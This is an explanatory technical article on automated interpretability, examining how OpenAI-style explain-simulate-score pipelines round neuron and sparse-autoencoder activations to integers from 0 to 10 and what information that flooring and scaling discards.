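# What is lost when neural activations are turned into integers for language models to read

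## How language models are used to explain neurons and features

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. Researchers used to do this by eye. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in the mid-2010s, researchers examined individual neurons in text-processing networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Modern language models have far too many neurons to inspect this way. In May 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4, its best model at the time, to do the work. The team showed GPT-4 short texts with a number beside each word for how strongly one neuron had responded there, and asked for a brief summary of the pattern.

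The activations given to the language model were integers from 0 to 10. A neuron's actual outputs are continuous, and their range varies from neuron to neuron. The explanation is therefore based on coarsely rounded values, and researchers use a coarse scale again when they test it. The information lost, and how much it matters, depend on the step at which the rounding happens.

### Activations, neurons and features

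A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("togetherness" may become "together" and "ness"). For each token it holds a long list of numbers, which its layers transform one after another. A neuron is a small unit within a layer that multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation on that token.

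The teaching page *Neuron Interpretation* gives an example of a neuron with inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The neuron then applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its activation is 0.666. Another neuron on the page has a negative sum, so its activation is exactly 0. Instead of ReLU, GPT-2, the older OpenAI model whose neurons the 2023 team explained, uses a smoother function that lets small negative values through, so its neurons are rarely at exactly zero.

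Individual neurons are hard to explain because many of them respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) still treats this as the basic difficulty of explaining neurons one at a time. One hypothesis is that polysemanticity arises because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. If that is right, it is better to explain these directions than individual neurons.

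A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to find such directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, took the internal state of a small open model at one token, a vector $x$ of 512 numbers, and computed

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c .$$

Each entry of $c$ is the activation of one feature. In one set of comparisons $c$ was twice as long as $x$; other sparse autoencoders have many thousands of features or more. The second formula rebuilds the original vector from the features, and training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make this quantity small:

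$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of all the feature activations, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that sets how heavily they count.

This is why most feature activations are exactly zero rather than just small. Every positive activation adds to the penalty, so training favors a feature being on only where it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty. Everywhere else, the sum inside the ReLU can be negative, and the ReLU then outputs 0.

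Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, explains one feature as "terms related to records and achievements in a competitive context". The feature's activation reaches 43.18 on the word "record" in a sentence about college football, but it is active on only 0.119% of tokens, or about one in 840. A random 64-token excerpt would contain 0.08 active tokens on average, or about one in every thirteen excerpts, which is why researchers don't explain features from random text alone.

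### Explain, simulate, score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and applied it to all 307,200 neurons in the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The model under study is called the subject model. GPT-4 served as both the explainer, which writes the explanation, and the simulator, which tests it.

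*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, the team gave the explainer the five excerpts with the highest single activations, which amount to 320 activations out of 3.84 million, or about one in 12,000. This selection discards far more than any rounding of the 320 could, but it is deliberate. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that the OpenAI team found strongly activating examples led to better explanations than random ones.

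The explainer receives the text as a list, with each line containing a token, a tab and the activation, according to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The table below is a worked example from OpenAI's prompts. The middle column holds the underlying activations, which the explainer never receives.

| Token | Activation | Integer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 |
| sense | 0 | 0 |
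| of | 0 | 0 |
| together | 1 | 3 |
| ness | 2 | 7 |
| in | 0 | 0 |
| our | 0.23 | 0 |
| town | 0.5 | 1 |
| is | 0 | 0 |
| strong | 0 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0 |

The highest activation in this example is 2.84, on the word "this" in "we're all in this together", which comes from a companion excerpt. The code scales this value to 10 and the others in proportion, and the weak response to "our" disappears. The explanation that goes with the two excerpts is "phrases related to community".

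The simulator receives the explanation and new text without activations, and predicts a value for each token on the same scale from 0 to 10. It has no access to the neuron or to the examples behind the explanation, so it can't use anything the explainer left out. In the example above, a simulator could infer from "phrases related to community" that "together" and "town" should be above zero, but not that "ness" should be 7 and "town" 1.

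The simulation score is the correlation between the simulated and true activations. It is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 when they are unrelated. OpenAI's code pools the tokens from all the test excerpts and computes a single correlation over them (*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, 2026). Because neurons activate rarely, a random set of test excerpts may contain almost nothing to predict, so Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts.

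They also had a stricter test, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. It replaces the real activations in GPT-2 with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes. The test can't use a value on a 0–10 scale until someone converts it back into the neuron's own units. It also takes a lot of computation, so correlation became the usual measure.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. In one layer that the team examined closely, the average score on mixed excerpts was 0.147. Some of the low scores are due to the neurons themselves, since a short sentence cannot cover a neuron that responds to five unrelated things.

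That was a major reason to apply the method to sparse autoencoder features, and Cunningham and colleagues did so within months. Their features scored higher than neurons and other directions in the early layers, but the advantage shrank toward the last layer. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version of the protocol for features. It rescales the activations to integers from 0 to 10, gives GPT-4 five of the twenty strongest fragments to explain, then simulates the activations on five other strong fragments and five random ones. The simulator was the weaker GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's public interface did not return GPT-4's token probabilities, which the scoring needs.

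In one explanation that Cunningham and colleagues printed, GPT-4 wrote that a feature responds to the number 5 and also shows "moderate to low activation for personal names and some nouns". So an explainer can use the sizes of the integers, not only which tokens are above zero. The other four explanations in the list give topics without mentioning strength.

Simulation scoring is still in use in 2026. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses Google's Gemini Flash to predict activations from 0 to 10 and correlates the predictions with the real activations. OpenAI's list of tokens and activations is also still used, in Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, an explanation type adapted for newer models. Newer methods, used alongside these, mark the active tokens in running text or ask the testing model yes-or-no questions.

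### Where continuous values become integers

Rounding can affect the examples given to the explainer, the simulator's predictions, and the true values that researchers compare with those predictions. Researchers often report only that activations were "scaled to 0–10", which hides differences in where the rounding happens.

Rounding the activations in the explainer's examples limits what an explanation can contain. If two tokens have quite different activations that are both rounded to 3, the explainer cannot tell those activations apart, and no later step can restore the difference.

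OpenAI's simulator has eleven possible answers per token, the integers from 0 to 10. The code averages these integers, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each, so the prediction is usually a fraction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which treats the method of Bills and colleagues as the dominant framework, describes the simulator as outputting integers. That is true of its individual answers but not of the predictions used to calculate the score. The simulator in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* can write decimals directly, because its instructions specify numbers between 0 and 10 and give 3.5 and 8.2 as examples.

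OpenAI's code correlates the simulator's averages with the neuron's original activations, without rescaling or rounding the originals. Other groups may have done this differently. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper on a new kind of sparse autoencoder, describes a scoring method in which activation values are "binned and normalized to be integers between 0 and 10", and simulated activations are then correlated with true ones. The description does not make clear whether the team rounded only the values given to the explainer or the true values as well.

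If the true activations are rounded before scoring, the score may not detect that an explanation misses a feature's faint activations. Any activation that falls into the zero bin becomes zero, so a simulator that predicts zero there is scored as correct. If the true values are left continuous, the same prediction counts as a small error. Scores from the two procedures are therefore not strictly comparable, even when the scale and formula look the same.

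### Why integers

The closest thing to a stated reason for using integers in OpenAI's code is a comment that 0 to 10 can represent any range of positive activations. A neuron that peaks at 2.84 and a feature that peaks at 43.18 are both scaled to a maximum of 10, so the same instructions and worked examples can be used for both. The developers also warned in the code that the simulator's scale is arbitrary and that its values should not be read as real activations. But a common range only requires rescaling, which would work just as well with decimals, so it does not explain the rounding.

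The following is inference from how the system works. The simulator calculates its averages from the probability of each possible answer at a single position in the text. That is easy when every answer is one token, as "7" and "10" are for OpenAI's models. A value like 7.04 would usually take several tokens, so its probability would have to be calculated over several steps. OpenAI's faster simulator gets the predictions for a whole excerpt in a single pass, which would not work if answers were longer than one token.

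Length probably mattered too. Lee and colleagues point out that OpenAI's format takes four times as many tokens as the plain text, because each token of text is followed by a tab, a number and a line break. Their prompts in this format averaged 2,338 tokens, and most of the models they used could take in about 4,096. If each activation had needed two more tokens for a decimal point and a digit, the five excerpts alone would have added 640 tokens. Even with integers, OpenAI's developers disabled one of their worked examples because prompts that included it sometimes exceeded the limit.

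Both of these inferred reasons are weaker now. Current models accept far longer prompts, and a simulator that writes its predictions as decimals does not need one-token answers. Short numbers still cost less, since most providers charge by the token.

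## Dividing by the maximum and cutting to integers

OpenAI's code turns activations into integers in four steps. It sets negative activations to 0, divides by a maximum activation, multiplies by 10 and drops everything after the decimal point. For an activation $a$ and a maximum $m$, the integer in the prompt is

$$n = \min\left(10,\ \left\lfloor \frac{10\,\max(a, 0)}{m} \right\rfloor\right).$$

The brackets with only a lower edge mean rounding down, or flooring. The outer minimum caps the result at 10 for any activation larger than $m$. If no activation in the excerpts is positive, every token gets a 0.

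It is easy to miss that the scaled values are rounded down, because phrases like "scaled to integers from 0 to 10" suggest rounding to the nearest integer. In OpenAI's "community" example, "together" scales to 3.52 and becomes 3 instead of 4, and "our" scales to 0.81 and becomes 0 instead of 1.

Published descriptions often don't specify whether scaled activations are rounded down or rounded to the nearest integer. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to models that take in both images and text, maps negative values to 0 and the neuron's maximum to 10, with "discrete values" in between. Either rule fits that description. For activations spread evenly between two integers, the two rules give different results half the time.

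The table below works through a feature with a maximum of 8. The last column shows the same activations if the maximum were 40.

| Activation | On the 0–10 scale | Floored | Rounded to nearest | Floored, maximum 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1.0625 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 2.625 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4.0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 7.9 | 9.875 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

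With flooring, only the maximum gets a 10. All other activations fall into ten bins, 0 to 9, each 0.8 wide for this feature. With ordinary rounding, the bins for 0 and 10 are half as wide as the others, so fewer weak activations become 0.

### What the integers leave out

Setting negative activations to 0 discards their sign and size. This hardly matters for the neurons that OpenAI explained, since GPT-2's activation function never goes below about −0.17. It doesn't matter at all for a sparse autoencoder that ends in a ReLU, since its activations are never negative. But many newer language models, including the Llama family, have gated neurons, whose output is the product of two numbers. One of these can be strongly negative, so the output can be too. An activation of −6 then looks the same as an activation of 0 in the prompt. A researcher who wants the negative side can flip all the signs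 and explain the neuron a second time.

Dividing by the maximum removes the absolute size of the activations. The public collection *pythia 12b neuron dataset examples* lists the texts that most strongly activate each neuron of Pythia-12B, an open language model. The first neuron in the first layer peaks at about 2.48, while the largest activation in the collection is 61.8, about 25 times as high. Once both peaks are scaled to 10, the explainer can't tell which neuron has the larger outputs. This loss is mild, because a neuron's effect on the rest of the network also depends on the weights that follow it, so a high peak does not by itself mean a large effect. Anyone who keeps the maximum, $m$, can also reverse the division.

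The "continuous" activations in that collection also look rounded, probably to 16-bit floating-point numbers. Between 2 and 4, those numbers are 1/512 apart, and the value 2.478516 is 1,269/512 to the digits given. This rounding is harmless because a bin on the 0–10 scale is 0.248 wide for this neuron, about 127 times that spacing.

Cutting to integers removes the differences between activations in the same bin. In the table's example, activations of 0.85 and 1.55 both become 1 when floored, although one is almost twice the other, while 0.75 and 0.85 get different integers. The difference between a value and its rounded version is the quantization error. If activations are spread evenly within bins of width $w$, the mean squared error is $w^2/12$ for ordinary rounding and $w^2/3$ for flooring. Flooring does worse because all its errors are in the same direction. For the feature with a maximum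 of 8, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 0.23 with rounding and 0.46 with flooring. A reader who knows the values were floored can reduce the error to that of rounding by adding half a bin to each.

The bins all have the same width, so the relative error is much larger for weak activations. A floored 9 covers activations from 90% of the maximum up to the maximum, so the top of the bin is about 11% higher than the bottom. A floored 1 covers 10% to 20% of the maximum, a factor of two, and a 0 covers everything from zero to 10%.

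That last bin is the worst case, and adding half a bin doesn't help there, because it holds both tokens where the feature is weakly active and tokens where it is off. For the Neuronpedia feature that peaks at 43.18, an activation of 4 becomes 0, the same value as when the feature is off. OpenAI's instructions also say that a non-zero value means the neuron has found what it is looking for. A token that weakly activates the neuron is therefore shown to the explainer as a counterexample, a token that supposedly doesn't activate it.

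OpenAI's code has an optional setting that repeats the list without the zeros when fewer than 20% of the integers in the excerpts are non-zero, so that the active tokens stand out. The second list is made from the scaled integers, so it also omits weakly active tokens whose integers are zero.

This matters if weak activations have a large effect in the model, and there is some reason to think they do. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest activation range accounts for only a very small share of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different from those behind high ones. The integer scale has the smallest relative error near the top of the range, which is the part that matters least by share of causal effect.

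### Which maximum to divide by

The maximum $m$ is the only number in the formula that isn't a property of the token. It could be the largest activation in the excerpts in the explainer's prompt or the largest in the whole dataset. OpenAI's explainer code accepts a maximum from the caller but then replaces it with the maximum of the excerpts in the prompt. If those are the strongest excerpts in the dataset, their maximum is also the dataset's maximum, so the replacement changes nothing.

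The choice of maximum matters when the excerpts don't include the feature's strongest activations. Suppose a feature has a maximum of 8 across the dataset but only 4.0 in the excerpts. Dividing by 8, multiplying by 10 and flooring turns activations of 0.75, 0.85, 2.1 and 4.0 into 0, 1, 2 and 5. Dividing by 4 instead gives 1, 2, 5 and 10. The second set separates the weak values better, but it doesn't show the explainer that the feature reaches only half its dataset maximum in these excerpts.

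If the excerpts peak at 0.7, neither choice works well. Dividing by 8 makes every token 0, so the feature appears inactive to the explainer. Dividing by 0.7 makes the strongest token 10, as if the text were one of the feature's best examples. To get explanations that cover weak activations, a researcher has to either keep the common scale and use more levels, or use a separate scale and tell the explainer how it relates to the full range.

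OpenAI's slower simulator, which predicts one token at a time, mixes two scales in one prompt. Most of its worked examples contain several excerpts, and the code divides by the highest activation across all of them. For the example that shows how to predict a single token, the code divides by the highest activation in that excerpt alone, which can be on a later token that the simulator does not see. The prompt describes both as activations from 0 to 10, so a 7 can mean different things in different examples, though the effect is probably small.

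A maximum is also fragile because it comes from a single token. If the feature in the table reached 40 on one stray token, all the other values would shrink by a factor of five. As the last column shows, 4.0 and 7.9 would both become 1 and the rest would become 0. This is plausible because language models often have unusually large internal values at the first token of a text.

People who rescale activations for other purposes often avoid the maximum for this reason. Sinabs, a library for spiking neural networks (networks whose units communicate in pulses), has a function that rescales a network according to its activity on sample data. By default it uses the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of activations stay below. One extreme token barely changes this percentile, but the top 1% of activations are all capped at the same value.

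For a sparse feature, the percentile has to be computed from active tokens only. The Neuronpedia feature is active on 0.119% of tokens, so the 99th percentile of its activations across all tokens is 0, and dividing by it is impossible.

Even without outliers, the maximum $m$ depends on how much text the researchers ran through the model. More text gives more chances for a stronger activation, so $m$ tends to rise. The same activation on the same token can then get a lower integer just because the dataset was larger.

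### How much survives in a model case

The size of the loss depends on how a feature's activations are spread between zero and the maximum. As an illustration, suppose the activations on active tokens follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Weak values are then the most common, and the chance that an active token's activation exceeds $x$ is $e^{-x}$.

If the activations on active tokens are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1, the largest of $N$ is on average $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N}$, which is 7.49 for 1,000 active tokens and 12.09 for 100,000. Each bin is a tenth of the maximum. With a maximum of 7.49, each bin is 0.749 wide, and flooring turns $1 - e^{-0.749}$, or 53%, of the active tokens into 0. With a maximum of 12.09, the share is 70%. Ordinary rounding turns only values below half a bin into 0, so many of these tokens stay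 above 0.

| Rule | Active tokens behind the maximum | Active tokens that become 0 | Bits per active token | Correlation, active tokens only | Correlation, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1,000 | 53% | 1.9 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Round to nearest | 1,000 | 31% | 2.2 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Floor | 100,000 | 70% | 1.3 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Round to nearest | 100,000 | 45% | 1.7 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The column of bits measures how much the integer reveals, on average, about an active token. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If integer $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$, the average is the entropy

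$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

Eleven equally common integers would carry $\log_2 11$, or about 3.5 bits. The floored integers carry 1.9 bits because they are used very unevenly. The integers 0, 1 and 2 cover 89% of the active tokens, and the six integers from 5 to 10 cover only 2.4%.

The two correlation columns compare the integers with the true activations. The last column applies when the feature is off on nearly all tokens, as sparse features are. The correlations are high even where more than half of the active tokens have become 0, because correlation depends on squares and products. Strong tokens therefore contribute most to it, and the integers track those well. In the first row, the 53% of active tokens that go to 0 contribute 17% of the feature's total activation and only 4% of the sum of the squared activations.

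For the same reason, the 0.98 correlation between integers and activations is a poor measure of what an explainer can learn from the integers. A feature might respond strongly to sports records and weakly to records kept in an archive. If the weak responses all fall in the bottom bin, the explainer gets no evidence of the second meaning, but the correlation barely drops.

Where a feature is active can be more informative than how strongly it is active. Suppose a feature is on for 0.119% of tokens, as in the Neuronpedia example, with the same exponential distribution and maximum of 7.49 as before. An exact record of which tokens in random text are active, without their strengths, carries about 11.2 bits per active token because the feature is so rare. The floored integers carry only about 6.7 bits, despite having eleven levels, because they are 0 for more than half of the tokens where the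 feature is on. Rounding to the nearest integer instead gives about 9.3 bits.

Rounding up instead would be a simple way to avoid this, because every active token would get at least a 1 and a 0 would mean that the feature is off. The integers would carry about 13 bits per active token, and they would correlate with the true activations about as well as they do with flooring. Rounding up suits only features that are exactly zero most of the time, since a GPT-2 neuron has slightly positive values on many tokens where nothing of interest is happening. It also preserves even the faintest activations, some of which may be noise.

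These figures describe random text, but explainers usually get the strongest excerpts. In the exponential case, the five strongest of 1,000 active tokens would be at about 10, 8.7, 8.0, 7.6 and 7.2 on the scale. If each is in a different excerpt, every excerpt has a prominent peak, and the explainer is unlikely to miss the main pattern. In these excerpts, flooring hides weak activity on the tokens around the peak.

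### Other ways to place the bins

Equal-width bins are a poor choice for skewed activations if the aim is to spread information evenly over the integers. Two alternatives are quantile bins, which each hold the same number of active tokens, and logarithmic bins, which each cover the same ratio of strongest to weakest activation.

The table below compares the three schemes for the same exponential distribution with a maximum of 7.49. Each has ten bins for active tokens, labeled 1 to 10, and uses 0 for inactive ones. In the logarithmic scheme, bin 10 covers the upper half of the range, bin 9 covers the next quarter, and the widths keep halving down to bin 2, with bin 1 covering the rest.

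| Bins | What a 10 covers, as a share of the maximum | Bits per active token | Correlation of the labels with activations | Correlation after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 90–100% | 1.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Quantile | 31–100% | 3.3 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Logarithmic (halving) | 50–100% | 2.8 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Quantile bins carry the most information because ten equally common labels give $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. But one bin covers everything from about a third of the maximum upward, and the other nine only separate weaker activations. Logarithmic bins are a compromise. They separate an activation at 1% of the maximum from one at 3%, and their top bin is narrower than the top quantile bin.

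Both alternatives have labels that are not proportional to activations, which explains most of their lower correlations. An activation at a tenth of the maximum gets a 6 from the quantile bins and a 7 from the halving bins, so an explainer that took 7 to mean 70% of the maximum would overestimate the activation sevenfold. Replacing each label with the average activation in its bin, as in the last column, recovers much of the lost correlation. A researcher can do that with the simulator's predictions before scoring. The explainer's prompt would instead have to describe the scale, and the explainer would have to apply the description correctly.

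It is hard to improve on equal-width bins if the goal is a high correlation, since correlation depends most on accuracy for the strongest activations. But they give too little detail near zero for an explanation that also has to cover weak activations. Changing the number of levels by one makes little difference, so Anthropic's scale of 0 to 9 has the same weakness.

Some researchers use an ordering or a single threshold instead of numbered bins. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which explains features of language models that generate text by diffusion, gives the explainer texts in order from most to least strongly activating and marks the active words. The order shows which texts activate the feature more strongly, but not by how much. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts that single out only the tokens at or above the 90% quantile, which amounts to using two quantile bins.

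### How much precision activations need

Several results are relevant to how fine the scale should be, but none directly compares explanations made with 11 levels to those made with, say, 100.

The most relevant measurement comes from Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*. They treat a sparse autoencoder as a way to send a message. The sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the original vector. A good autoencoder is one that keeps the message short for a given accuracy, an idea known as minimum description length. If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the length is at most about

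$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a typical token, they assume 7 bits per strength and get 1,405 bits per token. About 950 of those bits identify the active features, and the other 455 give their strengths. Cutting each strength to one of eleven levels would reduce the total to about 1,175 bits. As in the exponential case, identifying the active features takes more bits than giving their strengths.

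The 7 bits are an assumption. To find the precision a feature needs, Ayonrinde and colleagues set a limit on reconstruction error, train autoencoders that stay within it, and lower the precision of the activations until the error exceeds the limit. They then compute the entropy of the rounded activations with the formula above and sum it over all features. They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with a limit of 0.0150 on the mean squared error. Storing each non-zero activation in roughly 5 bits changed the error by about 0.0001 on average, which is less than 1% of the limit and about as much as the error varied between training settings.

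Five bits allow 32 levels, about three times as many as the 0–10 scale. If those levels are equally spaced, the squared error grows with the square of the bin width, so ten bins over the same range would add about 0.001, or 7% of the limit. Flooring without adding half a bin back would add about four times that. This rough extrapolation assumes that the errors of different features don't build on one another. It suggests that using eleven levels would noticeably affect the reconstruction without coming close to ruining it.

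There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this test. First, its autoencoders learned strokes of handwriting, and the activations of a language model's features may be distributed differently. Second, it measures how well a vector can be rebuilt, and a small error on each feature does little harm to that. Such errors can matter more when writing an explanation, because a few weak activations can be the only evidence of a second meaning.

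The required precision also depends on the desired accuracy. Under the formula for quantization error, each extra bit halves the bin width and cuts the squared error to a quarter, so no number of bits is enough in general. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used description length to compare ways of breaking down the internal states of DINOv3, a vision model, which also required choosing the fidelity at which an activation counts as reconstructed.

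Their main finding raises a different problem for the 0–10 scale. They replaced single directions with blocks of several directions that switch on and off together, and found that the blocks described the activations more compactly. The concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions. One block, for example, responded to a rabbit's face, and its coordinates distinguished the nose from the eyes. One integer per token can record the block's overall size, which shows how strongly the concept is present, but not its position, which takes several numbers that can be negative.

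Fel and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with known concepts. An ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53% of the variance of each concept's contribution, compared with 93–97% for the blocks. In the exponential case above, flooring the activations preserves about 95% of their variance. The 53% and 95% figures come from very different settings, but if real concepts are multi-dimensional, the choice of what to measure can lose far more information than rounding does.

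The evidence closest to the question of explanations comes from comparing two of Lee and colleagues' prompts for GPT-2 neurons. Both show the excerpt as normal text with brackets around the highly activating tokens, followed by a list of those tokens. One also gives the tokens' activation values. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average simulation score was 0.207 without the values and 0.197 with them. With GPT-4, it was 0.168 without them and 0.172 with them. The standard errors were between 0.003 and 0.006, so neither difference is clearly more than chance.

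If an explainer does no better with the activation values than without them, finer values are unlikely to help it. This is some evidence that the loss within bins matters little for the explanations people were getting in 2023. It is weaker evidence about the loss at zero, because both prompts left out the weakly active tokens. The scores were also low throughout, and a one-sentence explanation of a polysemantic neuron can convey little about differences in activation strength, however precise the values in the prompt are.

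## How well language models read the numbers they are shown

An explainer might not use the integers at all. If every strongly active token belongs to an idiom, it can write "common idioms" from the words alone, whether the numbers beside them are 5s or 9s. Where the prompt puts the numbers affects how easily the explainer can use them.

### Prompt formats

OpenAI's list puts one token and one integer on each line and covers every token in the excerpt, so the explainer also gets the words that don't activate the neuron. But the excerpt no longer looks like ordinary text, and Lee and colleagues consider the format unnatural and hard for a person to follow. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) still includes a prompt that pairs each token with an activation from 0 to 10, with a note that higher values mean a stronger match.

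*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the list but wrote the activations to one decimal place, such as 0.2. GPT-4o explained each feature from its eight strongest excerpts in this form, although the simulator still answered in integers from 0 to 10. With a fixed number of decimals and no rescaling, features with higher peaks get more levels. A feature that peaks at 1 has ten levels above zero, while one that peaks at 40 has 400. The paper doesn't compare these explanations with ones made from integers, so it shows only that a decimal format can work.

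In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) leave the excerpt as running text, put double angle brackets around the active tokens, and list the strengths of those tokens after the excerpt. In one example, the brackets enclose "over the moon", and the list gives "over" a 5, "the" a 6 and "moon" a 9. The list omits inactive tokens, which saves space. The explainer has to match each strength to its place in the text, but this is easy when only a few tokens are active.

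Brackets can also preserve faint activations. If researchers bracket every token with a non-zero activation, a token whose integer is 0 still looks different from one where the feature is off. An earlier version of the format, which EleutherAI published in 2024, had an option to bracket only tokens above a chosen share of the excerpt's maximum. This helped with features active on many tokens, but it left faint activations unmarked.

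Other formats leave out activation strengths. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* gives the explainer the most strongly activating tokens and about 24 tokens of text around each, and its listed settings don't mention activation values. Its *np_max-act-logits* adds the ten tokens that the feature most promotes as the next word, to try to replicate an Anthropic method. The explanations are too short to describe differences in strength. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash explained three features in different layers of Llama 3.1 8B with the single word "cute". Liu and colleagues' *NeuronScope* prompt marks the active tokens and asks what makes the neuron activate strongly, but it doesn't describe any numbers either.

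### Explanations with and without the values

Lee and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues have both tested what happens when the prompt leaves out the activation values.

Lee and colleagues found no clear difference in simulation scores between their prompts with and without values. To compare the prompts further, five of the authors rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. The team also measured how similar each explanation was to the known answer in 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns that OpenAI had built around such answers.

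Paulo and colleagues tested more than 500 features from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. Llama 3.1 70B wrote each explanation from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with or without the list of activation strengths. The researchers scored each explanation by how well it separated 100 excerpts or markings that fit the feature from 100 that didn't. They drew the active excerpts evenly from weak to strong activations. A random explanation scores about 0.51 on all three measures.

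| Test | Explainer | Measure | Without values | With values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Human rating, 1–5 | 4.20 | 3.84 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4 | Human rating, 1–5 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Similarity to puzzle answer | 0.851 | 0.849 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4 | Similarity to puzzle answer | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Fuzzing, median | 0.75 | 0.76 |
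| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Detection, median | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Embedding, median | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Showing the values made a large difference only to the human ratings of GPT-3.5's explanations, which were 0.35 points lower with the values than without them. That gap is more than four times its standard error. Lee and colleagues suggest that explainers struggle when a prompt is too complex. The gap nearly disappeared with GPT-4, so this may have been a problem of weaker models.

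Paulo and colleagues describe a slight increase in scores from including the values. The medians rose by 0.01 on two measures and stayed the same on the third. Scores vary so widely between features that two independent samples of 500 features would often differ by that much by chance. Using the same features in both conditions makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the effect is tiny either way.

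However, these scores could not have shown much benefit from the values, because they test only whether a text or token fits the feature. An explanation scores no higher for correctly describing where the feature activates strongly or weakly. Simulation scores can reward such a description, but they showed no clear gain from the values either.

One of the worked examples in Paulo and colleagues' prompts could teach an explainer to look at the numbers without reading them carefully. The example has three excerpts containing idioms and comes from an optional version of the prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The sample reasoning includes the claim that the activations are highest in the first and third excerpts, but the peaks are 9, 8 and 8, and the second excerpt has the highest average. The final explanation, "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment", doesn't mention activation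 strength.

In EleutherAI's 2024 experiments, giving the explainer model extra information, such as activation strengths, did not significantly improve scores. The model tended to overanalyze and produce vague explanations. EleutherAI thought the cause might be the model's size and the reduced numerical precision it ran at.

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Paulo and colleagues report testing the explainer with incorrect values in the prompt, for example by shuffling them among the active tokens. If the explanations stayed the same, the explainer would clearly not be using the values. Their explainers also date from 2023 and 2024. Whether newer models could use the values better depends partly on how well they read numbers in general, and there is much more evidence about that.

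### How tokenizers split digits

A language model receives a number as one or more tokens, not as a quantity. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, groups digits differently in different model families. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

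Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. GPT-5's tokenizer cuts digits into groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group at the end.

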